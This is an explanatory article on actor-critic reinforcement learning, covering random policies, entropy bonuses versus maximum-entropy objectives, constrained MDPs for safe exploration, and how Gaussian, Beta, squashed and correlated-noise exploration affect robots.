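# Entropy regularisation, random policies and safe exploration in actor-critic reinforcement learning

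## What are an actor, a critic and a random policy, and what does safe exploration mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Actor-critic methods are a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In most of these methods, the actor gives every action a probability, and the program draws the next action at random from those probabilities. Such a rule is called a random (or stochastic) policy. The random draws are also how the agent explores, because they sometimes lead it to try an action other than the one that currently looks best and observe the result. A bad action does very little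 harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can break the machine or injure somebody. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without such harm.

### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes a state s (for example, the positions and speeds of a robot's joints), takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

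The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. V(s) is the expected, or average, return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of a. A positive advantage means that a is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

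### One turn of the actor-critic loop

The actor is usually a neural network with parameters θ, which takes in a state and puts out action probabilities. The critic is a second network, here one that estimates V. A single turn goes like this:

1. The program samples an action a from π(a|s).
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The critic compares its old estimate, V(s), with a better-informed one, r + γV(s′). The difference Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the temporal-difference error. The critic moves V(s) a little way towards the new figure.
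4. The actor treats Â as an estimate of the advantage and changes its parameters by η Â ∇log π(a|s), where η is a small step size.

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more probable. The update therefore makes the action more likely next time if the outcome was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse.

In an invented example, a robot car brakes or accelerates with probability 0.5 each. It brakes and gets a reward of 1. The critic's estimates are V(s) = 5 for the current state and 6 for the next, and γ is 0.9, so Â = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. If the actor keeps one adjustable score per action and turns scores into probabilities with the standard softmax formula, a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of braking from 0.50 to about 0.535. Real training runs average over large batches of such steps, and algorithms differ in the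 details. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for instance, also samples its actions from the policy, but it improves its actor through a learned Q instead of the formula in step 4.

Why should this crude procedure climb towards a higher return? In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved what people now call the policy gradient theorem. If J is the expected return and d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s (discounting later visits), then

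∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

The gradient contains no derivative of d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and observing the results. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the inner sum is the average of ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) over actions drawn from the policy, and one sampled action gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average.

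Action probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) to get the advantage therefore leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, and it can remove a lot of noise. An earlier algorithm, Williams's REINFORCE, used raw returns with no learned critic, and Sutton and colleagues report that it learns much more slowly. They also proved that a scheme with a critic converges, but only to a local optimum, and only if the critic's form matches the actor's. The large neural-network critics now in use generally lack that form, so the theorem can guide their use but doesn't guarantee convergence.

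### Why the actions are random, and how to measure randomness

Every update in step 4 concerns the action the agent took, so the actor learns only about actions it samples. If the robot car always brakes, it will never learn what accelerating would have done, however long it trains.

Small probabilities are nearly as bad as zero. If the car accelerates with probability 0.01, there is still a 13% chance that it has never accelerated after 200 visits to the same state. When it does accelerate, the update is large, because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. Sutton and colleagues explain that this division corrects for the policy's oversampling of its favourite actions. The correction is exactly right on average, but it comes in rare, large, noisy steps, and an action with probability zero gets no correction because it is never sampled.

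There is another reason to prefer a random policy, which has to do with stability. A method that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can flip from one action to another when an estimate changes by a hair. Probabilities move smoothly instead, and smoothness is what makes gradient steps possible in the first place. (A random actor is not strictly necessary. Some actor-critic methods learn a deterministic actor and add noise to its output during training.)

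The standard measure of how random a policy is in a given state is its entropy:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.056 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero. For n equally likely actions the entropy is log n, the maximum for n actions. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, an integral replaces the sum and the result can be negative. A normal distribution has an entropy of 1.42 nats when its standard deviation is 1, and a negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. Many actor-critic algorithms reward the actor for keeping its entropy high.

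Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the actions. A policy that brakes 99% of the time and accelerates into a wall the other 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and so does a policy that brakes 1% of the time and accelerates into the wall the other 99%.

### Harm while learning, and harm afterwards

Researchers worried about dangerous trial and error before AI safety became a research field. According to Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Moldovan and Abbeel proposed an algorithm in 2012 that must guarantee a way back to its initial safe state. Safe exploration became a named problem in AI safety when Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They conceded that it was arguably already the most studied of the five.

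Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules either pick actions at random or treat whatever is untried as promising, and neither accounts for danger. Amodei and colleagues suspected that cleverer exploration could be worse, since a bad plan that an agent follows coherently over many steps may do more damage than random actions. Engineers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as an override that makes a helicopter gain altitude when it is near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it looks much less promising for an agent that runs a power grid.

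Safe exploration means avoiding harm while the agent is learning. Whether the finished policy is safe is a separate question. A robot can crash a thousand times in training and end up with a policy that never crashes. Training in a simulator can hurt nobody and still produce a robot that is dangerous when it starts work in the real world.

An agent can earn a high return without being safe, either during training or afterwards. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports an example from a task where steps on grass count as unsafe. DrQ-v2, a strong conventional algorithm, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training before it reached the highest return of any method. Its final policy still drove on the grass some of the time, because it had been trained only to maximise return. The methods that trained inside a learned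 simulator took no unsafe steps during training, but this follows directly from the set-up, since those agents never touched the real environment while they trained.

The goals of a safe final policy and few violations during training can also conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as separate aims and explains that an agent that is cautious in training explores less, so it may miss a better route to its goal, including a safer one. An action can look dangerous merely because the agent knows little about it, and the agent can only find out whether it is dangerous by trying it.

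Researchers differ on when a safe reinforcement learning method must be safe. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines safe reinforcement learning to cover both training and deployment. Wachi and colleagues find that some algorithms guarantee safety during training, while others aim for it only after the policy has converged and merely encourage it before then. A method described as safe may therefore not guarantee safety during training.

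### What a safety constraint demands

To say anything exact about harm, one has to put a number on it. The usual tool is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds to the MDP a cost c(s,a), separate from the reward, and a limit d. In the simplest version the cost is 1 whenever something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c is the expected total cost, defined just like the expected return (with or without discounting). A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

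One could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every accident. OpenAI's release of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for safe exploration research, included an example of how this can fail. A self-driving car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this formalism, the CMDP, as the prevalent approach of recent years.

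Some people object that a person still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, which seems right. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular widget.

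A CMDP in this basic form limits an average, and an average is not what most people have in mind when they ask for safety. There are at least three different demands that one might make:

- **A limit on expected cost.** The average total cost per episode stays at or below d.
- **A limit on the probability of failure.** The chance that anything unsafe happens during an episode stays at or below some p.
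- **No failure at all.** Nothing unsafe ever happens, at any step.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes much the same division, into expected, probabilistic and state-wise limits.

A delivery robot has two routes. The corridor earns a reward of 4 and is free of collisions. The shortcut earns 10, but the robot always hits something once on the way, which adds a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.25 per delivery. The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut with probability 0.25 and earns 5.5 on average. Its expected cost is 0.25, so it is a valid solution of the CMDP, but it hits something on one delivery in four. A hospital that tolerates at most a 5% chance of collision would reject it, as would a hospital that tolerates no collisions.

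The best policy here is also random. A robot that had to commit to a single route could only take the corridor, and would earn 4. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman (1999) with the general result that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that stays fixed over time but may have to randomise.

The robot's expected cost equals its probability of failure, but in general the two differ. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every delivery has an expected cost of 1 and fails every time. A policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in 1% of deliveries, and none in the rest, also has an expected cost of 1 but fails in only 1% of them.

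Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.05, the chance of failure is at most 5%, but a limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the chance of failure. For an episode of T + 1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns 1 − p/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −p/(T+1) to each safe step, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, that total is the number of unsafe steps minus p, so the requirement keeps the probability of failure at or below p. With discounting, the guarantee is slightly weaker, by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

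Every policy that the recipe accepts meets the limit on failure, but the recipe also rejects some policies that meet it. For example, the policy with 100 unsafe steps in 1% of deliveries is well within a 5% limit on failure, but the recipe rejects it because its expected number of unsafe steps per delivery is 1, which is above 0.05.

A limit on average cost cannot rule out failure entirely if it allows any cost above zero. Some hazards still call for ruling it out. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, where going over even once can cause irreversible damage. They describe such constraints as hard to learn, and say that engineers often enforce them with an external filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms with safety guarantees during training typically require limits to hold at every step,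 while algorithms that limit total cost usually aim for safety only after convergence.

A random policy is unlikely to avoid failure entirely over a long run, even if it rarely chooses a fatal action. An actor that gives a fatal action a probability of one in a thousand at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Cutting that probability to one in a million raises the chance to 99.9%, but the chance of surviving a million steps is still 37%.

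## Which actions does a random policy try?

Most random policies in use can make a fatal action very unlikely but cannot rule it out. A policy's support is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability, or non-zero density if actions are continuous. The designer sets the support by choosing the actor's type of probability distribution. Training mostly changes how often the agent tries each action within the support.

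### Softmax policies for discrete actions

When the agent chooses from a list, the actor usually turns its scores (the logits f₁, …, fₙ) into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(aᵢ|s) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Akrour, Peters and Neumann, in *Constraint-Space Projection Direct Policy Search*, describe softmax as a usual choice for discrete actions. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. With two actions, a gap of 5 between the logits leaves the worse action a probability of 0.7%, and a gap of 10 leaves it about one in 22,000. The agent will still eventually try the worse action unless the designer masks it, which removes it from the available actions.

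A softmax policy chooses from a list of legal actions, so it always stays within the action limits. Some designers therefore use it for continuous control too, dividing each motor's range into a few levels. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that several high-profile applications of PPO did this, and that it greatly increases the number of parameters when there are many action dimensions. For a robot arm with 7 joints and 11 levels per joint, a softmax over every combination needs about 19 million logits. Treating the joints separately needs only 77, but then the random part of one joint's movement can't be coordinated with another's.

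### Gaussian policies and the action limits

For continuous actions, most actors use a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The network maps the state to a mean μ(s) for each action dimension. In PPO, the standard deviation σ is usually the same in every state, as Akrour and colleagues describe. In SAC, the network also outputs σ(s), so the agent can explore widely in one state and hardly at all in another.

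A Gaussian policy has infinite support, so it can sample actions beyond a physical limit such as a motor's maximum torque. If the permitted range is −1 to 1 and the actor samples with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 32% of its samples fall outside the range and must be converted into permitted actions.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every sample above 1 with 1 and every sample below −1 with −1. The actions sent to the motor then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. If the original Gaussian has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent applies exactly full torque on 34% of steps.

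Clipping can also distort learning. In *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021) attribute a bias in the estimates to the mismatch between infinite support and a bounded range. Whether there is a bias depends on which action the program uses in the update. The gradient of the Gaussian's log-density with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², so in the example above a sample of 1.6 gives 3.2. If the program stores the clipped action instead, it computes 0.8, and the update is wrong. If it keeps the original sample and treats clipping as part of the environment, the gradient is right on average but needlessly noisy, because samples of 1.1 and 1.6 lead to different updates even though they have the same effect on the motor.

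SAC squashes its samples instead of clipping them. It draws a Gaussian sample u and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function whose values lie strictly between −1 and 1:

u = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a = tanh(u).

The support is now every action between the limits, without the limits themselves (rounding in the computer aside). The density needs a correction, because tanh squeezes the outer parts of the line much more than the middle. Near u = 2 it shrinks a small interval to about 7% of its width. The same probability now sits in a fourteenth of the space, so the density there is about 14 times higher. In general

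log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − log(1 − a²),

where N is the Gaussian density, and with several action dimensions the terms add up.

This correction can give the policy two peaks instead of one. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) takes μ = 0 and σ = 1 to represent an untrained SAC policy. After squashing, the policy's density is 0.40 at a = 0 but 0.77 near a = ±0.96, so actions close to the limits are the most likely. For μ = 0, the two peaks appear once σ exceeds about 0.71. After training, the usual practice is to deploy tanh(μ), which here is 0. That action is the policy's median but not its mode, because it lies at the lowest point between the two peaks.

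The correction also matters for entropy. Widening the Gaussian raises the entropy of u without bound, but the entropy of the executed action rises at first and then falls as more samples land near the two limits. An algorithm that rewarded the entropy of u would therefore reward randomness that does not carry over to the executed action.

*Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists two problems with squashing, vanishing gradients near the limits and lopsided action distributions, and describes both as long-known faults that the field accepts for computational convenience. The gradients vanish because the slope of tanh, 1 − a², approaches zero near the limits. At a = 0.99 the slope is 0.02, so a change in μ moves the action about 50 times less than it would in the middle of the range, and an actor that has drifted to a limit is slow to come back. *Beyond Distributions* also objects to using a distribution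 with infinite support for a finite range. That objection is fair against clipping but seems weaker against squashing, since the squashed distribution is confined to the range.

### Beta policies

The Beta distribution lives on a bounded interval from the start. The network puts out two positive shape parameters, k and m, for each action dimension. The density of a point x between 0 and 1 is proportional to

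xᵏ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵐ⁻¹,

and a simple stretch maps x onto the motor's range. When k = m = 1, the distribution is uniform. When both parameters are above 1, there is a single peak, and the density falls to zero at the limits. With k = m = 2, for example, the agent picks from the top 1% of the range about three times in 10,000 steps, whereas a uniform policy would do so a hundred times. A Beta policy can also pile up against a limit, but only if a shape parameter is 1 or less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the gradients and log-probabilities become delicate when the shape parameters are very small or the action is close to a limit, and gives this as the reason why squashed Gaussians remain common.

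Petrazzini and Antonelo trained PPO with Beta and Gaussian policies on a simulated lunar lander and on a car-racing task with image input. The Beta policy had a higher final reward on both, and its success rate in car racing was 63% better than the Gaussian's. Two simulated tasks are weak evidence that the Beta policy is better in general. It also did better in a small test problem in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, where the action range was deliberately wider than the region with any reward so that the limits couldn't affect the result. This suggests that the limits don't fully explain the Beta policy's advantage.

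### Policies with more than one peak

Suppose a robot car is heading straight for a tree and can pass it on the left or the right. A single Gaussian that covers both options has its peak in the middle, where the tree is. A Gaussian actor that maximises reward will normally settle on one side instead, and then rarely try the other.

A mixture policy avoids this choice. The network puts out several means and standard deviations, together with a weight for each, and the program first picks a component according to the weights and then samples from it. The support is that of the components, so a mixture of Gaussians needs clipping or squashing just as a single one does. A hybrid policy works in much the same way, except that the components have names. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of drones that serve as a communication network. The actor first samples a mode m, such as serving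 users or recharging, and then samples the movement and bandwidth u for that mode:

π(a|s) = π(m|s) π(u|s, m).

More flexible policies came into use in imitation learning, where a program copies recorded demonstrations. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) lists several, including Implicit Behavioral Cloning, which uses a network to score state-action pairs with an energy function, and Diffusion Policy, which starts from noise and removes it in steps until a sequence of actions remains. The action distributions of such policies can have almost any shape, so their support is hard to state, and the actions may still need clipping at the limits.

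An imitation learner can learn from the good actions in demonstrations without knowing how probable its own samples are. Many actor-critic updates, however, need log π(a|s), which has a simple formula for a Gaussian or a Beta. A sampler that refines noise over many steps produces an action without its density, which then requires extra computation or an approximation. This is a practical reason why simple distributions have remained in use, and the 2026 imitation-learning study still compares a Gaussian with a Beta.

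### Noise from outside the actor

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 have a deterministic actor, a function μ(s) that puts out a single action. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's Q with respect to the action. During training, the program adds noise so that the critic has other actions to learn that slope from:

a = μ(s) + σξ, with ξ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

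When the agent acts, this is the same as a Gaussian policy with a fixed σ. It has infinite support until the program clips it, and if μ(s) is at the upper limit, clipping puts half of all samples exactly there. A Gaussian actor can learn to adjust σ, but in DDPG and TD3 the designer sets it. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found SAC easier to tune than TD3 because SAC's objective handles exploration.

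A program can also add noise to the actor's parameters θ:

a = μ(s; θ + ε), with a single draw of ε for the whole episode.

Raffin (2026), in *Exploration in Continuous Control RL*, illustrates the difference between action noise and parameter noise with a controller that has two parameters. One sets how strongly it reacts to an error, and the other how strongly it reacts to the error's rate of change. Action noise leaves both parameters unchanged and adds noise to the controller's output. Parameter noise gives the robot a slightly different controller for one episode, perhaps a stiffer one. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies*, point out that with action noise the agent may do completely different things in two identical states. Parameter noise keeps its response to a given state the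 same, at least within one episode.

The range of actions that parameter noise produces is harder to predict. In a linear controller, the disturbance is ε multiplied by the state, so it is large in some states and zero when the state is zero. If the network's last layer is a tanh, every perturbed action stays within the limits. Raffin lists smoothness and success with sparse rewards as the method's advantages, and poor scaling to large numbers of parameters as its main drawback.

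### Why independent noise explores so little

All the distributions above describe a single step. They don't specify how the randomness on one step relates to the randomness on the next, which greatly affects where the agent ends up.

In the usual set-up the program draws fresh noise at every step. Suppose that each action nudges a robot's hand by its noise, with standard deviation σ, and that the nudges add up. Over n steps the variance of the total is

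σ² Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(i − j),

where i and j run over the steps, and ρ(i − j) is the correlation between the noise on steps i and j. With independent noise, only the n terms with i = j survive, and the standard deviation is σ√n. If the program draws once and holds the draw, all n² terms equal 1, and the standard deviation is nσ. For 25 steps that makes 5σ in the first case and 25σ in the second. On a robot that takes 30 commands a second, 25 steps pass in less than a second.

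Each single action has the same distribution, and so the same entropy, in both cases. One agent can therefore jitter in place while another crosses the room, even though their policies are equally random by the usual measure.

Independent noise has another drawback on real robots. Raffin and colleagues explain that a physical robot acts as a low-pass filter, responding to slow changes in a command and smoothing out fast ones. Rapid disturbances mostly cancel out before they move the robot anywhere, but the motors still have to execute them, so the robot shakes and wears out while learning little.

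### State-dependent noise on real robots

Raffin and colleagues adapted an older idea, state-dependent exploration, to current algorithms. Their version, gSDE (generalised state-dependent exploration), works as follows:

1. The program draws a random matrix θ_ε from a Gaussian.
2. At each step it takes the features z(s) that the actor's last hidden layer computes for the current state.
3. It adds θ_ε z(s) to the actor's output, so similar states receive similar disturbances.
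4. After n steps it draws a new matrix.

With n = 1, gSDE draws new noise at every step, and with n equal to the episode length, it is close to adding noise to the last layer's parameters. The action at any single step is still Gaussian with a known density, so gSDE is fairly easy to use with SAC and PPO.

They tested SAC with several kinds of noise on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 10 runs of a million steps each. To measure shaking during training, they defined a continuity cost, which is 0 for a constant action and 100 for an action that jumps from one limit to the other at every step. The table gives the average return, with the continuity cost in brackets. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is an older kind of correlated noise, which drifts and is slowly pulled back to zero.

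| Noise during training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2562 (2.6) | 2600 (2.0) | 1661 (1.8) | 2216 (1.8) |
| Independent | 2994 (4.8) | 3394 (5.1) | 2434 (3.6) | 2225 (3.6) |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 2692 (2.9) | 2849 (2.3) | 2200 (2.1) | 2089 (2.0) |
| On the parameters | 2834 (2.9) | 3294 (2.1) | 1685 (2.2) | 2294 (1.8) |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2850 (4.1) | 3459 (3.9) | 2646 (2.4) | 2341 (2.5) |
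| gSDE, n = 64 | 2970 (3.5) | 3160 (3.5) | 2476 (2.0) | 2324 (2.3) |

Independent noise shakes the robot most on every task and doesn't lead to consistently higher returns. Parameter noise is much smoother and does well on Ant, but on Hopper it is hardly better than no noise. With n = 8, gSDE has the highest average return on three of the four tasks, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

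Stronger evidence comes from hardware. Raffin and colleagues ran their main tests on the elastic neck of a humanoid robot called David. Four tendons pull the neck into position. The researchers first tried independent noise and had to stop the experiment early, because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. The commands were already limited to forces between 10 and 40 newtons, so each action was within its permitted range and the damage came from the sequence of actions.

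With gSDE, SAC learned to control the neck in two hours. A second SAC controller was trained with independent noise and a filter that removed fast changes from its commands. On a test movement, the two learned controllers and an existing hand-designed one were about equally precise, with average errors below 3 mm. The controller trained with the filter was nearly twice as jittery as the gSDE one (a mean change of 0.38 degrees per step against 0.20), even though exploration had ended. At least in this comparison, the way the robot explored evidently affected the policy it deployed.

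They also spent about 8 hours of interaction training a four-legged robot to walk, and less than 30 minutes training a model car to drive round a track. Smooth noise did not prevent falls or crashes. An episode ended when the robot fell or the car's safety driver had to step in.

### Pink noise and other colours

Coloured noise also makes it possible to adjust the correlation over time. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. White noise (β = 0) has equal power at all frequencies, and its draws are independent. Pink noise (β = 1) and red noise (β = 2) have progressively more of their power in slow drifts. To produce coloured noise, a program generates random frequency components, scales each by f^(−β/2), converts the result into a sequence over time and rescales it to a variance of 1. Each value still has a standard normal distribution, so the sequence can replace ε in SAC's sampling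 formula.

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared noise colours in SAC and in MPO, another off-policy actor-critic algorithm. Pink noise did significantly better than white noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and the other alternatives over a wide range of simulated tasks, and the paper recommended it as the default for continuous control.

Later results are less clear. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2024) found that noise between white and pink worked best in PPO, and that more strongly correlated noise worked better when more copies of the environment ran in parallel. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) tested SAC and TD3 on 12 tasks, with 10 runs for each combination. On average, pink noise beat white noise with SAC but not with TD3. In runs paired by random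 seed, pink noise did not do better more often than chance would predict. A schedule that raised β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, modelled on the movements of human infants, did better 56% of the time, a statistically significant but modest advantage.

López and Cruz measured how the colour of the noise affects a robot's movements by driving a simulated arm with noise alone for episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's furthest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink noise and 61.4 cm with red noise. The commands were 19 times as jerky with white noise as with red. But strongly correlated noise can also push a robot into the boundaries of its workspace.

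López and Cruz then trained SAC 6,000 times on four tasks with an arm or a robot hand. Averaged over training, pink noise produced 53% as much jerk as white noise, and red noise 32%. The effect on learning was much smaller. Pink and red noise clearly sped up learning on the simplest task, in which the gripper only has to reach a point. On a task that involved picking up a block, 15 of the 48 coloured variants learned significantly more slowly than white noise. López and Cruz suggest that correlated noise keeps the gripper open or closed for long periods, which makes it hard to find a successful grasp by chance. At the end of training, no variant had a significantly higher success rate than white noise.

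These results support using red noise to protect the hardware more than to speed up learning. Even the protection is so far an inference, because López and Cruz measured jerk on commands in a simulator. In the same study gSDE learned worst of all, but its noise matrix stayed fixed for whole episodes of 50 or 100 steps, so this is weak evidence about the version with n = 8. The colour of the noise late in training made no measurable difference to learning. By then SAC has usually reduced σ, so little noise remains.

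## What does rewarding entropy change in the learning rule?

Policy-gradient training tends to make the policy less random. Each update raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, and the actor soon samples little else, whether or not it has found the best action. Entropy regularisation counters this by rewarding the actor for keeping its probabilities spread out. The term refers to two different methods, which can produce different policies from the same rewards.

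### Entropy now and entropy later

The older device is the entropy bonus. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Williams and Peng (1991). Two well-known algorithms that use it are A3C (2016), which runs many copies of the environment in parallel, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The program adds one term to the actor's update:

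θ ← θ + η [Â ∇log π(a|s) + α ∇H(π(·|s))].

The weight α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. The critic still predicts only reward.

For a softmax policy, the new term raises the scores of rare actions and lowers those of common ones. Its push on a rare action's score weakens as the action's probability approaches zero. If a robot car accelerates with probability 0.01, the push on that action's score is about 0.045α. At a probability of 0.0001, it is about 50 times weaker, so the bonus is much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. A Gaussian policy's entropy depends only on σ, so the bonus pushes log σ upwards with constant strength α in each action dimension and does not push on the mean. In PPO, σ is usually the same in every state, so the bonus acts on only a few parameters.

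The other device is the maximum-entropy objective, which changes what the agent is trying to maximise:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

Entropy counts as reward at every step, including future ones. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) took this objective from earlier work by Ziebart and others and built the SAC algorithm on it. Soft Q-learning, developed between that work and SAC, estimated the best possible Q directly and used its actor only to draw samples. SAC's critic instead evaluates the current actor, as in an ordinary actor-critic method.

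The terminology is inconsistent. Haarnoja and colleagues distinguish algorithms such as A3C and PPO, which use entropy as a "regularizer", from SAC, which maximises it. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, use "entropy regularisation" for SAC's entropy term and describe it as regularisation at the level of the reward. Results reported for "entropy regularisation" could therefore refer to either method.

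On paper the two are very close. Both move the actor in the direction

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ].

The entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective differ only in the critic. Q is the expected reward under the entropy bonus, and the maximum-entropy objective adds the entropy that the agent will collect later.

The choice between an entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective can change the learned policy considerably. For example, a robot might face two doors, where the left door leads to a passage with one possible move and the right door leads to a hall with four. Every route earns the same reward, the episode ends after the second move, and there is no discounting. Under the entropy bonus, the two doors have equal Q, so the robot learns to pick each half the time. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the right door has a Q higher by α log 4, because the robot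 can act at random in the hall. It learns to go right 80% of the time, which makes each of the five complete routes equally likely. The result is the same for any positive α.

If the robot could stay in the hall forever, with four equally good moves at each step and γ = 0.99, the entropy alone would be worth about 139α. At α = 0.1, that is nearly 14 units of reward for being where many actions are acceptable.

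### The soft Bellman equation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The maximum-entropy version is the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ].

The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy, so V(s) is the average Q plus α times the entropy in s. Q(s,a) leaves out the entropy in s itself, because the agent has already chosen a.

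To find the best policy, consider moving a sliver of probability from action b to action a. The average value changes in proportion to Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), and the entropy in proportion to log π(b|s) − log π(a|s). At the optimum the gain and the loss cancel:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ] / α.

This holds for every pair of actions, so the best policy is

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/α),

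and the value of the state under it is

V*(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/α).

The policy is a softmax over the action values divided by the temperature α. Each time one action's value falls α further behind another's, its probability relative to the other action shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A gap of 4.6α makes it a hundred times less likely than the other action.

V* is a smoothed maximum. It is always above the largest Q, by at most α log n when there are n actions, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as α approaches zero. If two actions are equally good, an agent that maximises only reward can mix them in any proportion, but with the entropy term, the only optimal policy gives them equal probability.

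### Three actions at three temperatures

Take a single decision with three actions whose values are 1, 0.9 and −5. The first two are nearly interchangeable, and the third is a bad mistake. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature α | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.9 | Action worth −5 | Entropy (nats) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.8% | 43.0% | 13.2% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
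| 1 | 52.4% | 47.4% | 0.13% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ % | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Lowering α from 5 to 1 makes the bad action a hundred times rarer and hardly affects the choice between the good ones. This makes softmax exploration more attractive than picking actions uniformly at random, because the agent keeps trying actions that might be best and mostly avoids those that look terrible. But the probabilities depend on the critic's estimates, and early in training a critic may wrongly rate the bad action at 0.8.

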